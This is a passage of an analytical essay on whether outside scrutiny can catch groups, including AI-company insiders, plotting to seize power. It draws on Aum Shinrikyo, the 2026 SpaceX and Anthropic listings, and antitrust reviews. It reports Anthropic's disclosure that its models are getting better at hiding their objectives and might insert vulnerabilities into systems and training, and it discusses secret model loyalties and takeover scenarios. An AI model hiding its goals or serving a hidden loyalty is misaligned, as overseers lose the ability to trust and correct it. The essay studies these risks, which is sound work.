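The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations compiled a long list of incidents before the subway attack, and Japanese police and lawyers have since added to it. These are the ones that might have led somebody to Aum:

- **1989:** Parents told police that Aum was kidnapping and assaulting recruits and their relatives.
- **4 November 1989:** Sakamoto disappeared with his wife and one-year-old son. Police did not pursue Aum, although somebody had left an Aum badge at the scene and a follower gave them a tip.
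- **June 1993:** About 100 people in Tokyo's Koto ward complained of fumes from a building linked to the group.
- **September 1993:** Two members pleaded guilty in Perth, Australia, to carrying dangerous chemicals on an aircraft.
- **March 1994:** Members abducted an innkeeper in Miyazaki prefecture for his money. The police there did not accept a complaint until September.
- **April 1994:** Lawyers opposed to Aum say they warned the Kanagawa police that Asahara was talking about sarin in his sermons.
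- **27 June 1994:** Sarin killed seven people in Matsumoto, and an eighth victim died years later. The three judges fell ill, but the police suspected a local man who kept chemicals at home.
- **9 July 1994:** A powerful smell spread from Aum's compound at Kamikuishiki, near Mount Fuji, and plants nearby died. Aum refused to let the police in, and they left.
- **January 1995:** Kyle Olson, an American weapons expert, argued that terrorists had used Matsumoto as a rehearsal and would attack the Tokyo subway next. He didn't name Aum.

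The list looks more damning now than it could have looked then, because a smell is usually harmless and no single police force had all of these reports. Kakimi, who took over the National Police Agency's Criminal Affairs Bureau in September 1993, told The Japan Times (2025) that the police did not regard Aum as dangerous then. Hindsight accounts for much less of how bad the officials' inaction looks after November 1994.

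### Four months with the evidence in hand

On 16 November 1994 the national police laboratory reported a breakdown product of sarin in soil from around the Kamikuishiki compound. The report came 142 days after the Matsumoto attack and 124 days before the subway attack.

In interviews for The Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to ‘go on the offensive’* (2025), Kakimi described how the police spent those 124 days. Within nine days, his bureau had a plan for some 600 investigators to search Aum's premises in two to three months, starting with a case about the confinement of a former nurse. On 15 December the agency's leaders discussed the plan for an hour and decided that a search was premature. In late February they settled on a search in early March with about 3,000 investigators, and on 17 March they effectively chose 22 March for it. Two days later senior investigators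 were arguing about the arrangements again. Kakimi intended to finalise everything on 20 March, but Aum attacked the subway that morning.

The police had reasons to hesitate. They lacked enough evidence to arrest suspects in the confinement cases, they feared for their officers' lives, and they needed protective clothing from the Defense Agency. They also had a problem of jurisdiction. Only the Nagano, Yamanashi and Kanagawa forces could investigate Aum, and the force with the people and equipment for a huge raid was Tokyo's, which had no Aum case of its own. It got one on 28 February, when members kidnapped Kiyoshi Kariya, a notary office employee, who died in their hands. (Tokyo had in fact had the fumes in Koto, and members had burgled one of the Tokyo police's own offices in November, but nobody seems to have connected these with Aum in time to use them.)

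Aum probably knew that the raid was coming. According to Kakimi's book, six followers were serving in the Tokyo police. Senate staff reviewed documents indicating that Aum members in the armed forces had passed on word of the raid, and The Japan Times (1997) reported that prosecutors had indicted a former policeman for allegedly leaking information about it. Takaji Kunimatsu, the national police chief, later said he had received a tip shortly before the attack that Aum might act because it expected a raid on 22 March, according to WWRN's *Aum tip preceded attack*. The Japanese government came to believe that Aum attacked the subway to disrupt the investigation, and the delay in raiding Aum gave it time to do so.

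This suggests that more scrutiny is not always safer. If a dangerous group can tell that officials are preparing to act against it, the officials may be in a worse position than before they noticed it.

### After the attack

More than 2,500 police began searching 25 Aum facilities on 22 March, two days after the attack, according to the Religion in Modern Asia Newsletter. They arrested Asahara on 16 May, and by early September they had carried out over 500 raids and arrested 398 members, including almost the entire leadership. The police moved this quickly partly because they had been preparing for four months, but their speed also shows that they had not been waiting for new legal powers.

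Aum was still dangerous during the raids. Members attempted further gas attacks, and on the day of Asahara's arrest a letter bomb maimed a secretary to the governor of Tokyo. But the organisation could not survive the attention. A court ordered it dissolved as a religious corporation on 30 October and declared it bankrupt in December. Japan executed Asahara and twelve followers in 2018.

The wider response to Aum also served other purposes. In December 1995 parliament required religious corporations to file yearly accounts and put those active in several prefectures under national supervision. Mullins reports a widespread view that the governing Liberal Democrats' real target was Soka Gakkai, a much larger religious group that supported their opponents. The Public Security Investigation Agency, which had few communists left to monitor, asked to use a 1952 anti-subversion law against what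 remained of Aum. Critics accused the agency of trying to avoid cuts, and a commission rejected the request in early 1997.

### What the money and secrecy could not buy

Aum had years of freedom, a lot of money and several hundred people in its science ministry, but it never came close to governing Japan.

Part of the explanation is incompetence. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, led a study of Aum's weapons programmes, published in 2011 by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. His team interviewed former members, including some on death row. According to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), the team found that the head of the biological programme, which failed, had trained in the wrong speciality. Asahara's lieutenants exaggerated their progress to please him. Hughes adds that the group trained its fighters haphazardly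 and never used the military helicopter it had bought. He doubts that its leaders had the focus for a sustained campaign.

Danzig's team also found that police pursuit of Aum was "remarkably lax", but that occasional police action frightened the group into shelving its programmes several times. This is some of the best evidence in the case for scrutiny. Even officials who understood very little delayed Aum, because its leaders could not tell how much the officials knew.

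Aum's larger problem, which better scientists would not have solved, was that it lacked nearly everything a government depends on. It had few voters and very few soldiers. Former members claimed it had recruited about 100 people from the armed forces, 60 of whom had already left the service. The forces admitted to 20, out of more than 200,000 personnel. A coup needs officers who expect it to succeed, and Aum's known helpers in the army were mostly non-commissioned officers who assisted with burglaries.

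Aum came much closer to mass murder than to seizing power. Chemical weapons experts told the Senate staff that tens of thousands could have died on the subway if the group had made fewer mistakes. Even then, the army, the police and the civil service would have remained in place, with strong reason to destroy Aum.

### What one case can support

The Aum case is evidence that a rogue group can do terrible things before anyone stops it, but much weaker evidence that such a group does so because nobody is looking. Police linked Aum to sarin in 142 days, whereas the public took 616 days to learn of ITT's first offer to the CIA, yet the faster discovery did not prevent the subway attack. Aum's registration as a religion, the boundaries between police forces and people's fear of the group protected it at least as much as obscurity did.

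The case also can't supply the share of rogue plots that authorities stop, which the break-even calculation needs. Aum is famous because the police failed, and if a local force had broken up a similar group in 1990, there would have been no Senate hearings about it. Reader writes that many American officials nevertheless generalized from Aum and came to expect that future terrorism would be chemical or biological, religious and indiscriminate. According to Reader, specialists now debate whether this distracted the United States from more conventional attacks before September 2001.

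A private group with its own powerful AI model would resemble Aum in some ways. It could run respectable businesses and buy computers openly, as Aum did through its own retailer. The evidence against it might be spread across several agencies, none of them responsible for combining it. Officials might also hesitate to interfere with a technology firm, as they did with a church, though no custom as strong as religious freedom would protect the firm.

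Aum left traces that a group using AI to seize power would not leave. Its work gave off fumes that smelled and killed plants, so its neighbours complained. Software produces no fumes, and although large datacenters are hard to hide, a group could rent computing power in someone else's datacenter. Parents of Aum's members went to the police, and some members fled or talked. AI systems doing the work would have no families to worry about them.

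Capable AI might also have supplied the expertise that Aum's scientists lacked, and perhaps given Asahara an accurate account of their progress, if he had wanted one. Aum's failures are therefore a poor guide to what a better-equipped group could destroy, but a better guide to what it could govern, at least while governing still requires the cooperation of soldiers and officials. If Hadshar is right that rogue groups will have to use second-rate models, defenders would have better ones.

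### Record of the case

| | Sakamoto murders | Matsumoto attack and weapons programme |
|---|---|---|
| What Aum did or hid | Killed a lawyer who represented members' families, with his wife and son, in November 1989 | Made sarin in secret and used it against three judges in June 1994 |
| Delay to exposure | More than five years | 142 days until the police laboratory found traces of sarin at Aum's compound |
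| Who revealed it | Aum members, who confessed after the 1995 arrests | Neighbours who complained of fumes, then police scientists |
| What followed | No arrests until 1995, then murder charges | Police planned a raid but delayed it; Aum attacked the Tokyo subway; mass arrests, dissolution and bankruptcy |

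## SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026: what a share listing reveals

Japan began to require yearly accounts from groups like Aum Shinrikyo only after the subway attack. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must publish its accounts and much else before it receives any money, and executives who lie can go to prison. In 2026 two frontier AI companies completed an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. The first was SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which counts as a frontier AI company because in February it bought xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot. Anthropic followed in November. OpenAI submitted a draft filing but has postponed its sale.

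Securities law made SpaceX and Anthropic explain precisely who controls them. It requires them to disclose much less about who can command their models, which matters more to anyone worried about a power grab.

### What the law requires

A prospectus must describe the company's business, main risks, lawsuits, directors, executive pay, large shareholders and dealings with insiders, and it must include audited accounts. The company must also add any other material information needed to keep the prospectus from being misleading.

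The Supreme Court set out the reasonable-investor test of what is material in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976). In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), it said that whether an event that may never happen, such as a merger still under discussion, is material depends on both its probability and its size. Even a small chance of a very large event can therefore be material.

A company may still keep quiet about some material facts. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue over pure silence under the main anti-fraud rule, but must point to a statement that the omission made misleading. Lower courts have also generally declined to require companies to disclose uncharged wrongdoing. An insider planning a power grab would therefore not always break securities law by failing to mention it.

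If a prospectus contains a false statement, buyers can sue the company, its directors, the executives who signed, the accountants who certified the figures and the underwriters (the banks that sell the shares). The company is liable even for an honest mistake, but the others can defend themselves by proving they investigated reasonably.

These rules also give companies a selfish reason to list every danger they can think of. Risk warnings help protect a company against later claims, and including one doesn't mean the company expects it to come true, according to *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026), a Reuters report in The Star. A long list may reflect the lawyers' caution more than the executives' beliefs.

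After the listing, the company files annual reports, shorter interim reports (traditionally every quarter) and prompt reports of certain events, such as a major contract or the departure of a top executive. SpaceX confirmed in a filing that its board had a committee studying a merger with Tesla, according to Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*. Management must eventually report on the company's financial controls too, and an outside auditor must give an opinion on them. SpaceX admitted in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that its controls did not yet meet all the standards. Its first report on them is due with its second annual report.

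The SEC does not judge whether a business is sensible or safe. The covers of SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and Anthropic's both carry a notice that the SEC has neither approved the shares nor vouched for the prospectus, and that claiming otherwise is a crime. The agency has leverage because a company cannot sell shares until its filing takes effect, so the staff can keep asking questions until they are satisfied with the disclosure.

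Usvyatsky and McKenna (2026), in *Post-mortem*, counted 56 comments in the SEC staff's first letter to SpaceX, against an average of 22 in a sample of 50 recent offerings. Three more rounds of comments followed. The staff asked about monthly users, revenue, tax, the useful life of equipment, shareholders' rights and how finely SpaceX should break down its AI business, among other subjects. All of these help an investor decide what the shares are worth. The public could not read the letters until 13 July, 31 days after trading began.

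The SEC may also have become less of a deterrent. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Presses SEC Chair Atkins on Enforcement Chief's Sudden Resignation* (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren complained of a "significant reduction in staff" in the enforcement division, whose director had just resigned. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) quotes a senator's claim to Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, that the agency had brought fewer new enforcement actions than at any point in a decade. Warren is the committee's senior Democrat and often criticizes Atkins, but a staff cut would weaken deterrence regardless of who complained about it.

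### What banks and investors check

The banks that underwrite a share listing see more of a company than the public does. In a process called due diligence, they interview executives, read contracts and board minutes, and collect written assurances from lawyers and auditors. Banks take this seriously mainly because they could be sued. But their pay gives them a reason to be less careful, because they earn a percentage of the money raised, normally only if the sale goes ahead. A bank that came across a plot to seize power would have good reason to stop the sale, but hardly any bank would know how to test an AI model for a secret loyalty.

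Investors want to know whether the share price is fair, given the risks. Before Anthropic published its prospectus, the financial data firm PitchBook scored the company on subjects including supplier dependence and governance in *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026). It gave governance 8.0 and expected the prospectus to move that score to between 5.5 and 8.5, depending partly on whether the founders kept control. In a scheme like this, a founder with too much power makes the shares cheaper, but the founder can accept the lower price and keep the power.

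Some investors do object before a sale. Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, officials responsible for public pension funds in New York and California, wrote about SpaceX's "novel and extreme" governance in their *Letter to SpaceX*. Their funds held more than $1 trillion. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) warned that buyers of the ordinary shares would have little or no voice even if their stake grew. These investors understood the problem in time and could refuse to buy, but SpaceX didn't need them because enough other people wanted the shares.

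### SpaceX: a founder nobody else can remove

SpaceX published its filing on 20 May 2026, 51 days after giving the SEC a confidential draft, and its shares began trading on 12 June. The shares it sold to the public carry one vote each. Musk holds 93.6% of a second class with ten votes each, which gives him 85.1% of all the votes, according to National Law Review's *SpaceX IPO Governance* (2026). He is chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. Only holders of the ten-vote shares can remove him as chief executive or chairman, so in practice no one can remove him from either post without his vote.

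SpaceX is therefore a "controlled company", the stock exchange's term for one in which a person or group has more than half the votes for directors. Such companies do not need a majority of independent directors or fully independent committees on pay and nominations. SpaceX told investors it would use some of these exemptions.

A shareholder who cannot outvote a chief executive can normally still sue, and a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents. But SpaceX's bylaws let shareholders sue on the company's behalf over directors' misconduct only if they hold, alone or as a group, at least 3% of the shares, a stake worth more than $53 billion at the offering price.

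For other disputes the bylaws lay down a fixed route:

1. The shareholder has to begin in a specialised Texas business court.
2. If a court finally rules that the case cannot go there, the shareholder has to take it to arbitration.
3. If a court refuses to send the case to arbitration, it goes to the federal court in Houston, and if that court has no jurisdiction, to the state courts of Harris County.

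The order determines where the most serious claims are heard. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* explains that only federal courts may hear fraud claims under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, so the business court cannot take them and they go to arbitration. Claims about the prospectus fall under the Securities Act of 1933 and can stay in the Texas court. In either venue, shareholders give up their right to a jury and cannot join together in a class action. Arbitration is also usually private, so a shareholder could prove fraud without the public hearing about it.

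Until September 2025 the SEC would not have let a company list on these terms. It then decided that compulsory arbitration should no longer hold up an offering. Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer to Implement the SEC's New* (2026) describes SpaceX as the first big company to use the change. The scheme may not survive. That article lists eight open legal questions, including whether a ban on class actions is enforceable without an arbitration agreement. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* are certain that someone will challenge the scheme, and think SpaceX could face an impractical number of separate arbitrations.

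Warren sent Atkins a 12-page letter on 9 June asking him to delay the sale (Quartz, 2026). According to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Calls on SEC to Delay SpaceX IPO* (2026), she wanted SpaceX to fill gaps in its valuation disclosures, make the risks of Musk's control clear and abandon arbitration before the sale. She also wanted the SEC to investigate index funds, because changes to the rules of major stock indexes could force the funds' investors to own SpaceX. The SEC let the sale go ahead three days later. SpaceX raised $75 billion, a record at the time, and the shares closed 19% up on their first day.

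Regulators, pension funds and a senator all knew about Musk's control before the sale, and their objections didn't change the outcome. The offering shows that even full disclosure can fail to restrain anyone, at least when what is disclosed is legal.

SpaceX did leave out one awkward episode, according to SOC Investment Group, an adviser to union-affiliated pension funds. Most of xAI's co-founders left between February and late March 2026, and Musk posted that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". In a letter reported in Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026), SOC told the SEC that neither fact appeared in the filing. SOC wanted to know whether xAI, valued at $250 billion in the merger, was still worth that. The departures matter to someone worried about power for a different reason, since senior people who have left can no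 longer refuse an order. Musk's post was public in March, but SOC's letter reached the SEC on 16 June, four days after trading began. (SOC itself owned no SpaceX shares.)

Outsiders still learned a good deal from the filing that they could not easily have learned while xAI was private. *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks* (Swift, 2026) called it one of the most significant views yet into the legal problems of running a frontier AI platform. For example, SpaceX disclosed that it had already lost access to some markets and faced allegations that people had used its AI products to make sexual images without consent.

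### Anthropic: founders, a trust and a long list of warnings

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft of its share-listing filing. It published the filing 147 days later, on 26 October, which gave investors 24 days to study it before trading began on 19 November.

According to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic's seven co-founders organised a company that holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, which makes Anthropic a controlled company too. But the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, chooses a majority of the directors and can remove them.

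Unlike SpaceX, Anthropic has a trust outside the chief executive's control that appoints most of its board. It is less clear how much this would help in a crisis. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by a writer on AI, concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely and can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. The trust takes over only once enough founders have left, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks more concerned with good governance than with AI safety.

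A founder acting alone would therefore face more formal obstacles at Anthropic than Musk would at SpaceX, but founders who acted together, with the support of loyal employees, would face few. Public shareholders could not stop the founders of either company by voting.

Anthropic devotes about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in its S-1 to risks, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The company warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that highly autonomous systems might do harm at scale without human involvement. It doubts that the whole insurance industry could cover the worst accidents. It also lists its dispute with the Pentagon as a threat to its business.

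Two of the warnings bear directly on power grabs. One is that AI could "concentrate power and wealth both within and between countries", and the other is that authoritarian governments might use it to build surveillance states. The passages Nolan quotes describe the first as a danger of AI in general. Amodei's own essay of January 2026 had also named AI companies as a danger.

The other warning is that Anthropic could lose visibility into its own operations, because its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. Anthropic also says that misaligned models could introduce vulnerabilities into its systems or into the training of later models. The models have become better at hiding their objectives, so Anthropic may become less able to measure how well aligned they are.

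Anthropic is describing an accident, but someone trying to seize power could exploit the same weakness. Hadshar's chain of secret loyalties works only if nobody inspects the training closely, and employees who no longer follow what the models are doing are less likely to notice a secret loyalty.

Readers of the filing disagree about how candid it is. Nolan calls the risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. Mowshowitz finds existential risk mentioned only briefly and in the passive voice, and thinks Anthropic plays down the danger to sound like a normal company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic wrote little about the risks to anyone else, and proposes a second kind of prospectus to cover them. The filing can be extraordinary for a company going public and still be milder than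 what Amodei says elsewhere, since he has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

Chakravorti's proposal points to the main limit of this kind of scrutiny. The law requires companies to disclose what could hurt the people buying shares, but a power grab could make those people richer while hurting nearly everyone else.

### OpenAI: a draft the public cannot read

OpenAI submitted its own confidential draft in June 2026 and said that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". Within weeks, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that it might wait for a higher valuation. On 1 December, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) confirmed the postponement. OpenAI was meanwhile trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had wanted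 $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors were less interested than it had hoped. *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (Radar Digital, 2026) reported that it had raised about $11 billion so far.

Outside OpenAI and its advisers, only the SEC's staff have a right to read the draft. As AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains, a company must publish its filing and every earlier draft at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. If OpenAI never reaches that stage, it may never have to publish them.

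Private investors can also ask questions, and fraud law protects them too. But they have no duty to tell the public what they learn, and they usually promise not to.

OpenAI's delay seems to be mainly about money, and there is no sign of a worse motive. But it shows that this form of scrutiny is partly voluntary, because a company that can raise $11 billion privately can choose when to face it. An insider with something to hide would have a strong reason to wait.

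### Unreleased models and who may use them

Securities rules require a company to describe its efforts to develop new products if that is material to understanding the business. They do not require it to list its unreleased models, name the people allowed to use them, or compare them with its public models. The company also does not have to publish how it divides its computing power between customers, research and other internal work.

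An outsider can learn from Anthropic's filing that its internal deployment is extensive and growing. Mowshowitz adds that the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. The same article puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. SpaceX describes data centers, long-term contracts with cloud providers and a plan to put AI computers in orbit as early as 2028. The public can't yet learn anything from OpenAI's draft. The figures from Anthropic and SpaceX show the size of the head start, but they would be the same whether a company used its computers to serve customers or to prepare a coup.

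An insider could also do a lot without it showing in the accounts. If a chief executive secretly spent $100 million of computing power on a private project, that would be about 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Accountants often start from a rule of thumb that an error of less than 5% is too small to matter. Under SEC guidance from 1999, however, they should not rely on that rule, and hiding an unlawful transaction can make even a small sum material. An investor who discovered the project might therefore have a good legal claim, but discovering it would be difficult.

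Voting rights show who can dismiss a chief executive, but not who can give orders to an unreleased model, whether the system records those orders or whether anybody reads the record. Auditors already check who can approve a payment and whether a colleague would notice a false one. Outsiders would learn more about a possible power grab from similar checks on the most capable models than from a longer list of risk factors, and the checks would not require companies to publish trade secrets.

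### A warning on the eve of the sale

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its central charge, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), is that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also pointed to Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

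Anthropic's own prospectus supports part of the charge, if Mowshowitz is right that its business plan involves a loop in which AI builds better AI. Hadshar thinks one company would need such a loop to build a robot army quickly and in secret. Prospective shareholders could therefore learn from Anthropic itself that it was working towards conditions that would make the most dramatic corporate plots possible. No law required it to stop, and the disclosure seems to have deterred few investors.

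The Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for about $81 billion. The price rose 17% on the first day, which valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion. Within a week the shares had fallen below $83, but by 4 December they stood about 45% above it, according to Fortune. These figures show no clear lasting effect of the statement. That is little evidence about whether the signers are right, because a share price reflects what investors expect to earn, and an investor could agree with the whole statement and still expect the shares to rise.

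### How often this kind of scrutiny catches wrongdoing

No listed company has attempted a power grab with AI, so the best available evidence concerns ordinary fraud. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales have studied who uncovers it and how much stays hidden.

For *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), they collected 216 cases of alleged fraud at American companies with more than $750 million in assets, from 1996 to 2004, and traced who first brought each one to light. Leaving aside the cases that the companies' own management disclosed, the shares were as follows for some of the main groups:

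| Who revealed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Reporters | 13% |
| Regulators outside the securities field | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| The SEC | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |

Investors, for whom companies write a prospectus, were among the least likely to uncover fraud. Employees did better because they had seen the evidence, but 82% of those the study could name said their employer had fired them, pushed them out or changed their duties. Money seems to have encouraged employees to come forward. In healthcare, where people who expose fraud against the government can claim part of the money it recovers, employees revealed 41% of the cases, compared with 14% in other industries.

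The study covers only detected frauds and predates the SEC's current whistleblower rewards. Its cases also came largely from class actions. If courts uphold SpaceX's ban on those, a future study built the same way could miss any fraud at SpaceX.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales returned to undetected fraud in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), using the 2002 collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, and regulators, investors and reporters examined them much more closely. If those clients had been no more dishonest than other companies beforehand, any extra fraud found among them implies that similar fraud went undetected elsewhere. For example, if investigators find fraud at nine in a hundred former Andersen clients but at three in a hundred other companies, ordinary scrutiny catches at most a third of frauds.

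They estimated that roughly a third of fraud is detected, and that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in any given year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%. The method assumes that Andersen's clients were typical and that the close examination found all of their fraud. It surely didn't, so the true share detected is probably lower.

Under the break-even formula, scrutiny that stopped a third of insiders' attempts would offset only a 1.5-fold head start. Even that holds only if outsiders stop every plot they detect and nobody ever stops a rogue group.

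The estimate applies only loosely to power grabs. Accounting fraud produces false numbers that eventually fail to match the cash in the bank, but a plot to seize power could leave the accounts accurate. Some people, such as investors who bet on a share price falling, make a living from exposing fraud, while shareholders might profit from a successful power grab. Courts can also compensate fraud victims years later, but they may no longer be independent if they learn of a successful power grab that late.

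Other differences suggest that a power grab would be easier to detect than fraud. An employee who would keep quiet about inflated revenue might well report a coup, and the police and intelligence services, which rarely take an interest in accounting, would investigate. Nobody can say whether a third is too high or too low for a power grab. The study of whistleblowers is probably a more reliable guide, because its main finding also fits ITT, where an employee and a columnist exposed what shareholders and the SEC had not. A prospectus cannot replace such people, but it can help them by giving them a public statement to compare with what they see at work.

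### Record of the case

| | SpaceX | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company did or hid | Gave Musk 85.1% of the votes and restricted shareholder suits; according to SOC, left out the departure of most xAI co-founders | Gave its founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters; warned that it might lose sight of its own models' work | Submitted a draft prospectus that remains confidential |
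| Delay to exposure | 51 days from confidential draft to public filing | 147 days from confidential draft to public filing | About six months so far |
| Who revealed it | SpaceX, because the law required it; SOC pointed out the omission | Anthropic, because the law required it | Nobody yet |
| What followed | Investors and a senator objected; the SEC let the sale proceed; SpaceX raised $75 billion | More than 1,000 people signed a statement calling the company unsafe; it raised about $81 billion | OpenAI postponed its listing to the first half of 2027 |

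## Antitrust review of AI partnerships, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI could postpone its prospectus, but it could not refuse competition authorities' demands for its internal documents. From December 2023, British and then US officials examined its partnership with Microsoft, and the US study also covered Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic. The officials read contracts and executives' messages that the public has never seen. They finished by March 2025 without ordering any of these companies to change anything.

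British antitrust officials had to work out who really controlled OpenAI. Anyone worried about a power grab would also want to know that, although none of these officials were looking for one.

### What the authorities can examine and order

In the United States, the Clayton Act forbids acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department enforce it. Companies must notify both agencies before most large deals, which in 2026 meant those worth more than $133.9 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Converts xAI Investment Into SpaceX Stake Ahead of IPO* (2026). The companies must then wait, normally 30 days, and either agency can extend the wait by demanding more documents. To block a deal, an agency must persuade a court. It can also challenge deals that companies did not have to report, even after completion.

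The European Commission can itself prohibit a merger. Companies must notify the Commission of a deal only if one gains lasting control of another and their sales pass certain thresholds. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can also prohibit a merger, or make a company sell what it has bought. Notifying the CMA is voluntary, so its staff also look for deals that companies haven't reported. It has jurisdiction only if the target's UK sales are large enough or the two companies together supply about a quarter of some product.

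British law recognises three levels of control. An investor with material influence can sway a company's commercial policy, one with de facto control can decide it, and one with legal control has a controlling interest. An investor's move to a higher level counts as a new merger, so the CMA can then review an old investment again.

All these authorities apply an economic test. They look for higher prices, worse products or rivals cut off from something they need. But a merger can make one person politically powerful without causing any of these. American courts rejected a broader test in the ITT cases. Governments have made some exceptions. British ministers can intervene to protect national security or the range of voices in the media, and the US government can stop foreign buyers on security grounds. These exceptions will rarely cover an American founder who buys another American AI company.

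Merger control also applies only to mergers and acquisitions, so it does not cover a company that builds the world's most powerful model with its own staff and rented computers. Being dominant is legal, but authorities can investigate a dominant company for abusing its position. In December 2025 the European Commission opened such cases against Meta, over rival AI assistants on WhatsApp, and Google, over its use of publishers' content for AI.

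### Microsoft and OpenAI

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to him and any employee who wanted to follow, and four days later OpenAI announced his return. The CMA suspected that Microsoft had moved from influencing OpenAI to controlling it, and opened a review on 8 December.

The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) found that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but did not control it. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion, had been OpenAI's only supplier of computing power, and held an exclusive licence to most of its technology. But it had no seat on the board and few formal votes, and it received less than an hour's notice of Altman's dismissal. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's help, but most of OpenAI's staff had also threatened to resign.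 The CMA judged Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver" in his dismissal and return.

That finding ended the case, because Microsoft had had material influence since 2019 and nothing had changed that the CMA could treat as a new merger. The CMA hadn't thought the 2019 investment worth investigating, because OpenAI was selling nothing in Britain. By 2023 it was too late to investigate it, since the CMA generally has only four months after a merger is complete and the important facts are known. An investor can therefore gain influence over an AI company while it is too small to prompt an investigation, and keep that influence once the company has become very important.

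The review's best result was changing what the companies admitted. OpenAI at first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither control nor material influence. In September 2024 it described five "critical inputs" that gave Microsoft leverage, and the CMA obtained examples of Microsoft using that leverage. Microsoft acknowledged its material influence during the investigation. Both companies had also described Microsoft's rights to approve some of OpenAI's business, but the CMA then found numerous instances in their internal documents that appeared inconsistent with their description.

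A reporter who received the same denials could not have demanded the documents. But the public can't read most of what the CMA found, because the published decision omits it at the companies' request. Readers learn, for example, that senior managers at Microsoft wrote a strategy paper about OpenAI in August 2023, but not what strategy they were considering.

The partnership also changed while the CMA was studying it. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board and gave it up seven months later. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up part of its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing power, which allowed OpenAI to pursue Stargate, a data centre venture with an initial budget of $100 billion. The January change helped persuade the CMA that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. The CMA doesn't claim to have caused that change, and OpenAI's need for more computing power than Microsoft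 was providing seems enough to explain it.

The change was good for competition, but it also gave OpenAI's insiders more freedom. Microsoft had been able to pressure OpenAI through its supply of computing power. A supplier in that position can restrain a chief executive, even if it acts only for commercial reasons.

The CMA's review of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI lasted 453 days. Its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) dates the start of the formal inquiry to 4 March 2025 and the decision to the next day, so nearly all the work happened before the statutory review period began. TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reports that critics suspected that government pressure to put economic growth first had guided the outcome. In January 2025, the government had replaced the CMA's chair with a former head of Amazon's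 UK business.

I think this is weak evidence of regulatory capture, because the CMA had already declined jurisdiction over similar deals in 2024, under the previous chair. The European Commission, which was under no pressure from British ministers, had also concluded that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI.

### The FTC's compulsory study

The FTC began its own inquiry on 25 January 2024 by sending orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet. It issued them under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand written answers about a company's business, management and relations with other companies without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The companies supplied information until September, and FTC staff published their findings on 17 January 2025 in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*.

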